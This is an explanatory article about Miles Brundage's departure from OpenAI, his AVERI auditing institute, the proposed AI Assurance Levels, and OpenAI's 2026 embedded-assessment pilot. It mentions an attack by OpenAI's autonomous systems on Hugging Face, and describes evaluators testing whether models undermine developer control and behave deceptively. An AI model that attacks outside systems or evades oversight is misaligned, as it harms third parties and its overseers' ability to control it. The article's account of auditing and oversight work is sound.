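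Brundage wrote in October 2024 that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time, which he thought would depend on safety culture, regulation, the progress of AI and how difficult safety turned out to be.

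The caveat makes the verdict much less damning, because nobody would expect a company to be fully prepared for systems that don't exist yet. But Brundage did not say that OpenAI was on track, and he wrote that the remaining gaps were substantial enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career. He did not list the gaps publicly, so readers could not judge how serious they were or check later whether OpenAI had closed them.

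For the same reason, outsiders can't tell how much his advice achieved. He wrote that he had told executives and the board "a fair amount" about what OpenAI needed to do, but the advice was private. Outsiders could credit it with a change only if they knew what he recommended, saw that the company did it, and ruled out other causes such as pressure from regulators. He called recent additions to the board a step in the right direction but didn't claim to have suggested them. He thanked Sam Altman, the chief executive, and others for comments on drafts of the post. OpenAI's leadership therefore probably knew about the verdict before he published it, which fits his remark that it was not controversial there, but this doesn't show that they acted on it.

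The team broke up when Brundage left. Its economists moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members joined various teams. Brundage worked with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to a new Mission Alignment team. Obsolete's *End of an Era* treated Brundage's departure as another sign that the old OpenAI was dead. The team's break-up might be seen as a further sign of this or, more charitably, as the company reassigning the work of a team whose leader had left.

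Rosie Campbell's departure soon after Brundage's counts against the charitable reading. She had worked closely with him on policy research, and she told colleagues that, with him gone and the team dissolved, there seemed to be no place inside the company to continue that kind of work. That work had included tests for dangerous capabilities and the governance of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Campbell also urged colleagues to consider that OpenAI's approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems. Achiam, who took over some of the team's projects, became OpenAI's chief futurist and left in July 2026, according to 爱范儿.

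## Why he left in 2024 and turned to outside audits

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, giving up what he called "essentially my dream job". In his announcement post, he gave three reasons and said it was hard to tell which mattered most.

Brundage left partly because he wanted more freedom to research and publish. He had no time for some of the research he thought important, and OpenAI had become so prominent, and its output reviewed from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every subject he cared about. He had helped write several versions of the company's rules for reviewing what staff could publish, and he thought some limits were reasonable. But he hadn't always agreed with OpenAI's approach, and he said "the constraints have become too much". He didn't name any paper that the company had blocked. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint alongside an earlier dispute, in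 which Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased. He wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and that the public is right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He had tried to be fair but was sure he had been biased to some extent. He hadn't mentioned this conflict of interest in his 2017 career advice.

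Finally, he felt he had done much of what he set out to do. He had given OpenAI's leaders his advice on AGI readiness, and he thought he could do more from outside to prepare the rest of the world.

After leaving, Brundage still said people should work at OpenAI "in many/most cases", particularly on safety and security. He thought policy research was more often better done outside the company than safety and security work was, though he wanted some people doing each kind of work both inside and outside. This distinction seems right, because a safety engineer needs the company's models and can often demonstrate that a fix works, while a policy researcher has to persuade people who may suspect that the employer influenced the research.

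### The suspicion that OpenAI ignored him

A less friendly reading is that Brundage left because the company had stopped listening to him. The break-up of his team and Campbell's departure soon afterwards make this plausible, and he didn't say in his post that anyone had acted on his advice. If he had been getting results, he might have stayed to see them through.

Brundage also praises OpenAI's growing investment in safety culture in the post, but that is weak counterevidence. Altman and other OpenAI staff had commented on drafts, and the company had offered his next project funding, early access to models and API credits (free use of its models through a programming interface). OpenAI promised not to review the project's publications. Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or appear to.

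His complaint about publishing carries more weight because he made it in spite of all this. It shows that OpenAI limited what he could say in public, but the post doesn't establish whether the company ignored what he said in private. His later criticism of OpenAI, as in the 2025 dispute over GPT-2, doesn't settle that question either, because he may have become more critical after he left.

### A change of mind about forecasting

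Brundage said outright that he had changed his mind about the value of forecasting AI progress. A few years earlier, he had told effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, that forecasting wasn't necessarily the best use of their time. He had reasoned that many of the right policies were the same whether powerful AI was five or twenty years away, so a more accurate forecast would change little.

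By 2024 he thought this left out the politicians. He wrote that most policymakers won't act until a problem seems urgent, and pointed to the many warnings about pandemics before COVID. A forecast could therefore affect whether anyone adopted good policies, even if it didn't change which policies were good. He wanted to combine measurements of what AI systems can do with projections of the trend and analysis of what particular policies would achieve.

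This gave him another reason to leave, since people often dismiss AI companies' warnings about rapid progress as hype. He accepted that he would lose some inside information, but thought the public evidence was strong enough. He also conceded that governments might still move slowly even if forecasting became very rigorous.

### An institute for auditing

Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, or AVERI, in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026. It aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal", as Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI*. He had proposed such audits in 2020. His short argument for them was that companies shouldn't audit their own safety, whether AI is an ordinary technology or an unusually dangerous one.

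AVERI is a think tank that is "not trying to be the auditors exactly". It plans a few pilot audits to show what is possible, but otherwise works on standards, tools and policy. Brundage's model for part of this is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US nonprofit that inspects financial auditors and dates from the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. AVERI would do something similar for AI auditors, using only "soft pressure". An organisation that judges other auditors' work would have a conflict of interest if it also competed with them for clients. Brundage also worried about firms turning out "zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit.

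AVERI has conflicts of interest to manage. Its funders include the foundation Coefficient Giving, the nonprofit Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company, and several current and former employees of frontier AI companies. None of the current employees are executives, and no donor provides more than half of AVERI's funding. Five AI developers, including OpenAI, have offered it API credits.

The insurance connection matters because AVERI promotes policies that could bring insurers business. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the long paper AVERI published at its launch, recommends that governments require frontier AI companies to carry explicit cover for AI risks when bidding for public contracts. Two co-authors work at the AI Underwriting Company. The donors who work at AI companies might want strict audits because they are worried, or lenient ones because they own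 shares. Readers can't tell which, because the launch announcement gives neither their names nor the amounts they gave. The paper suggests public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and AVERI could reasonably apply that idea to its donors.

### What an audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as work in which outsiders use non-public information to rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

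They insist on auditing the whole company because an auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the danger. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the flagship product, while a riskier version runs inside the company or at a particular customer.
- The company changes a filter or connects the model to a new tool after the audit, so the findings no longer apply.
- A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window helps to cause harm when it is part of a larger system that acts over many steps.
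- The public product is secure, but thieves can reach the model itself through the company's research computers. A stolen model comes without the safeguards around the product.

Auditors would therefore examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Hardware records can reveal training that the company did not mention. Governance includes who approves a release, how the company handles incidents and whether staff feel pressure to cut corners. Knowing these things helps an auditor judge how far to trust the company's documents.

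Auditors need access to internal risk assessments, decision records, staff and, for some purposes, versions of a model without its safeguards. A leak could give valuable research to a competitor or a dangerous system to a criminal. Brundage and colleagues propose having auditors work on the company's premises or on laptops it controls, and dividing sensitive material among team members. Companies already take such precautions when they let a potential buyer inspect their books. Software that lets auditors test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets is less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that no customer was using.

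### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in depth, so knowing only that a company passed one could easily mislead a reader. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can use | What they still take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–600,000 |
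| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals; safety documents; computing records; interviews across the company | That the areas they sampled are typical and the company isn't deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions; relevant internal messages; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
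| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; checks on the chips themselves; surprise inspections | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

They recommended Level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 only Level 1 was in use. They thought Level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and Level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

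The first two levels can expose mistakes and carelessness but are much less likely to expose fraud. To catch a company that lies, auditors need evidence it can't easily fake. At Level 3, they would account for its computing power, much as in the 2020 proposal. At Level 4, they would assume that the company will also try to corrupt the evidence. Several independently chosen teams would check one another's conclusions, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. If the company refused access without good reason, auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion.

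Suppose a developer claims that the model it sells can't reliably help anyone carry out a new kind of cyberattack. This example is invented, but the methods in it are real.

At Level 1, a small team gets three weeks with the model. The team switches off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and tries 300 times to get a working attack, failing every time. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of 300 failures would be about 5% (0.99^300), so the team can be fairly confident that the success rate is below 1% for attempts like its own. A more skilled attacker might do better, and even at a rate of 0.5%, someone who tried 1,000 times would succeed about five times. The team can properly report that it found no evidence of reliable help during three weeks of testing.

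Suppose the developer has also given one customer a version that it trained further on hacking. The Level 1 team never learns of this version, so its report is accurate but misleading. A Level 2 team would repeat some of the developer's tests and check that the model it examined was the one on sale, but it could miss the special version if its sample didn't include it.

Level 3 auditors would have a much better chance. They could see every declared model and compare the company's total computing use with its records. If they found the special version, they could test it, read the discussions that led to its release and question the people who approved it. They would still face the statistical limit, since no number of failed attempts proves an attack is impossible, but they would have much better grounds for thinking they had tested the right systems.

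### Who would do the auditing

Few people have the skills to audit AI companies, and many of them own shares in the companies they would inspect. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. Auditors could also hire specialists in fields such as biology. These are sensible ways to use a small pool of experts, but they don't add many people to it.

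The problem of payment is harder to fix, because an auditor whose client can hire someone else next year has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. The paper called for progress by the end of 2026 towards arrangements in which auditors don't depend on the companies they inspect. That September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) still described safety claims as based entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies had chosen.

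The pace of AI development adds to the difficulty. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that systems were changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues had anticipated this and wanted findings to expire automatically when a company made an important change. But they acknowledged that nobody had agreed how large a change should trigger a new review.

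### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In 2026 OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the software company Hugging Face. Evaluators had usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development.

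On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Staff from three of them, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, co-authored Brundage's auditing paper.

- **Apollo Research** would send six people for four months to examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
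- **Transluce** would spend six weeks reviewing the company's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire** would study the internal workings of models, chiefly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Goodfire fits the idea of an independent auditor least well. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared Goodfire's role to contract work and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

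The terms gave assessors more access than outsiders usually get, but OpenAI still controlled it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* said that its staff could read models' raw reasoning and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. Transluce took no payment. OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sent, decided whether to grant further access and could ask Transluce to remove confidential material from its report. Transluce could not publish anything about models that OpenAI used only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full findings. Transluce said the arrangement was not comparable to employee-like access.

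Critics said these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said talking to employees matters because they "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could ask to speak to staff it hadn't approved in advance.

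By early December one of the assessors, Apollo, was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

By the auditing paper's standards, the pilot falls between Levels 1 and 2. Its access to raw reasoning and internal safety documents exceeds that of much of the earlier outside testing, and Apollo's four months would be long enough for Level 2. But the narrow scope creates a risk of the first error on the paper's list, examining one system when the danger lies in another. And since OpenAI decides what the assessors see, they would have little chance of catching deliberate concealment.

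Outside assessors also face a version of the publication review that contributed to Brundage's departure. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo got better terms in November. According to the terms Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Apollo could use what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm something, Apollo could say so publicly, which at least shows readers where evidence is missing.

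AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The deadline creates the demand for audits that Brundage wanted, but also the pressure for quick, shallow ones that he feared. Even a thorough audit achieves little if the company can ignore it. Miranda Bogen, who formerly led responsible AI work at Meta, has argued that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe and called for audits that can change what companies do, according to *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).
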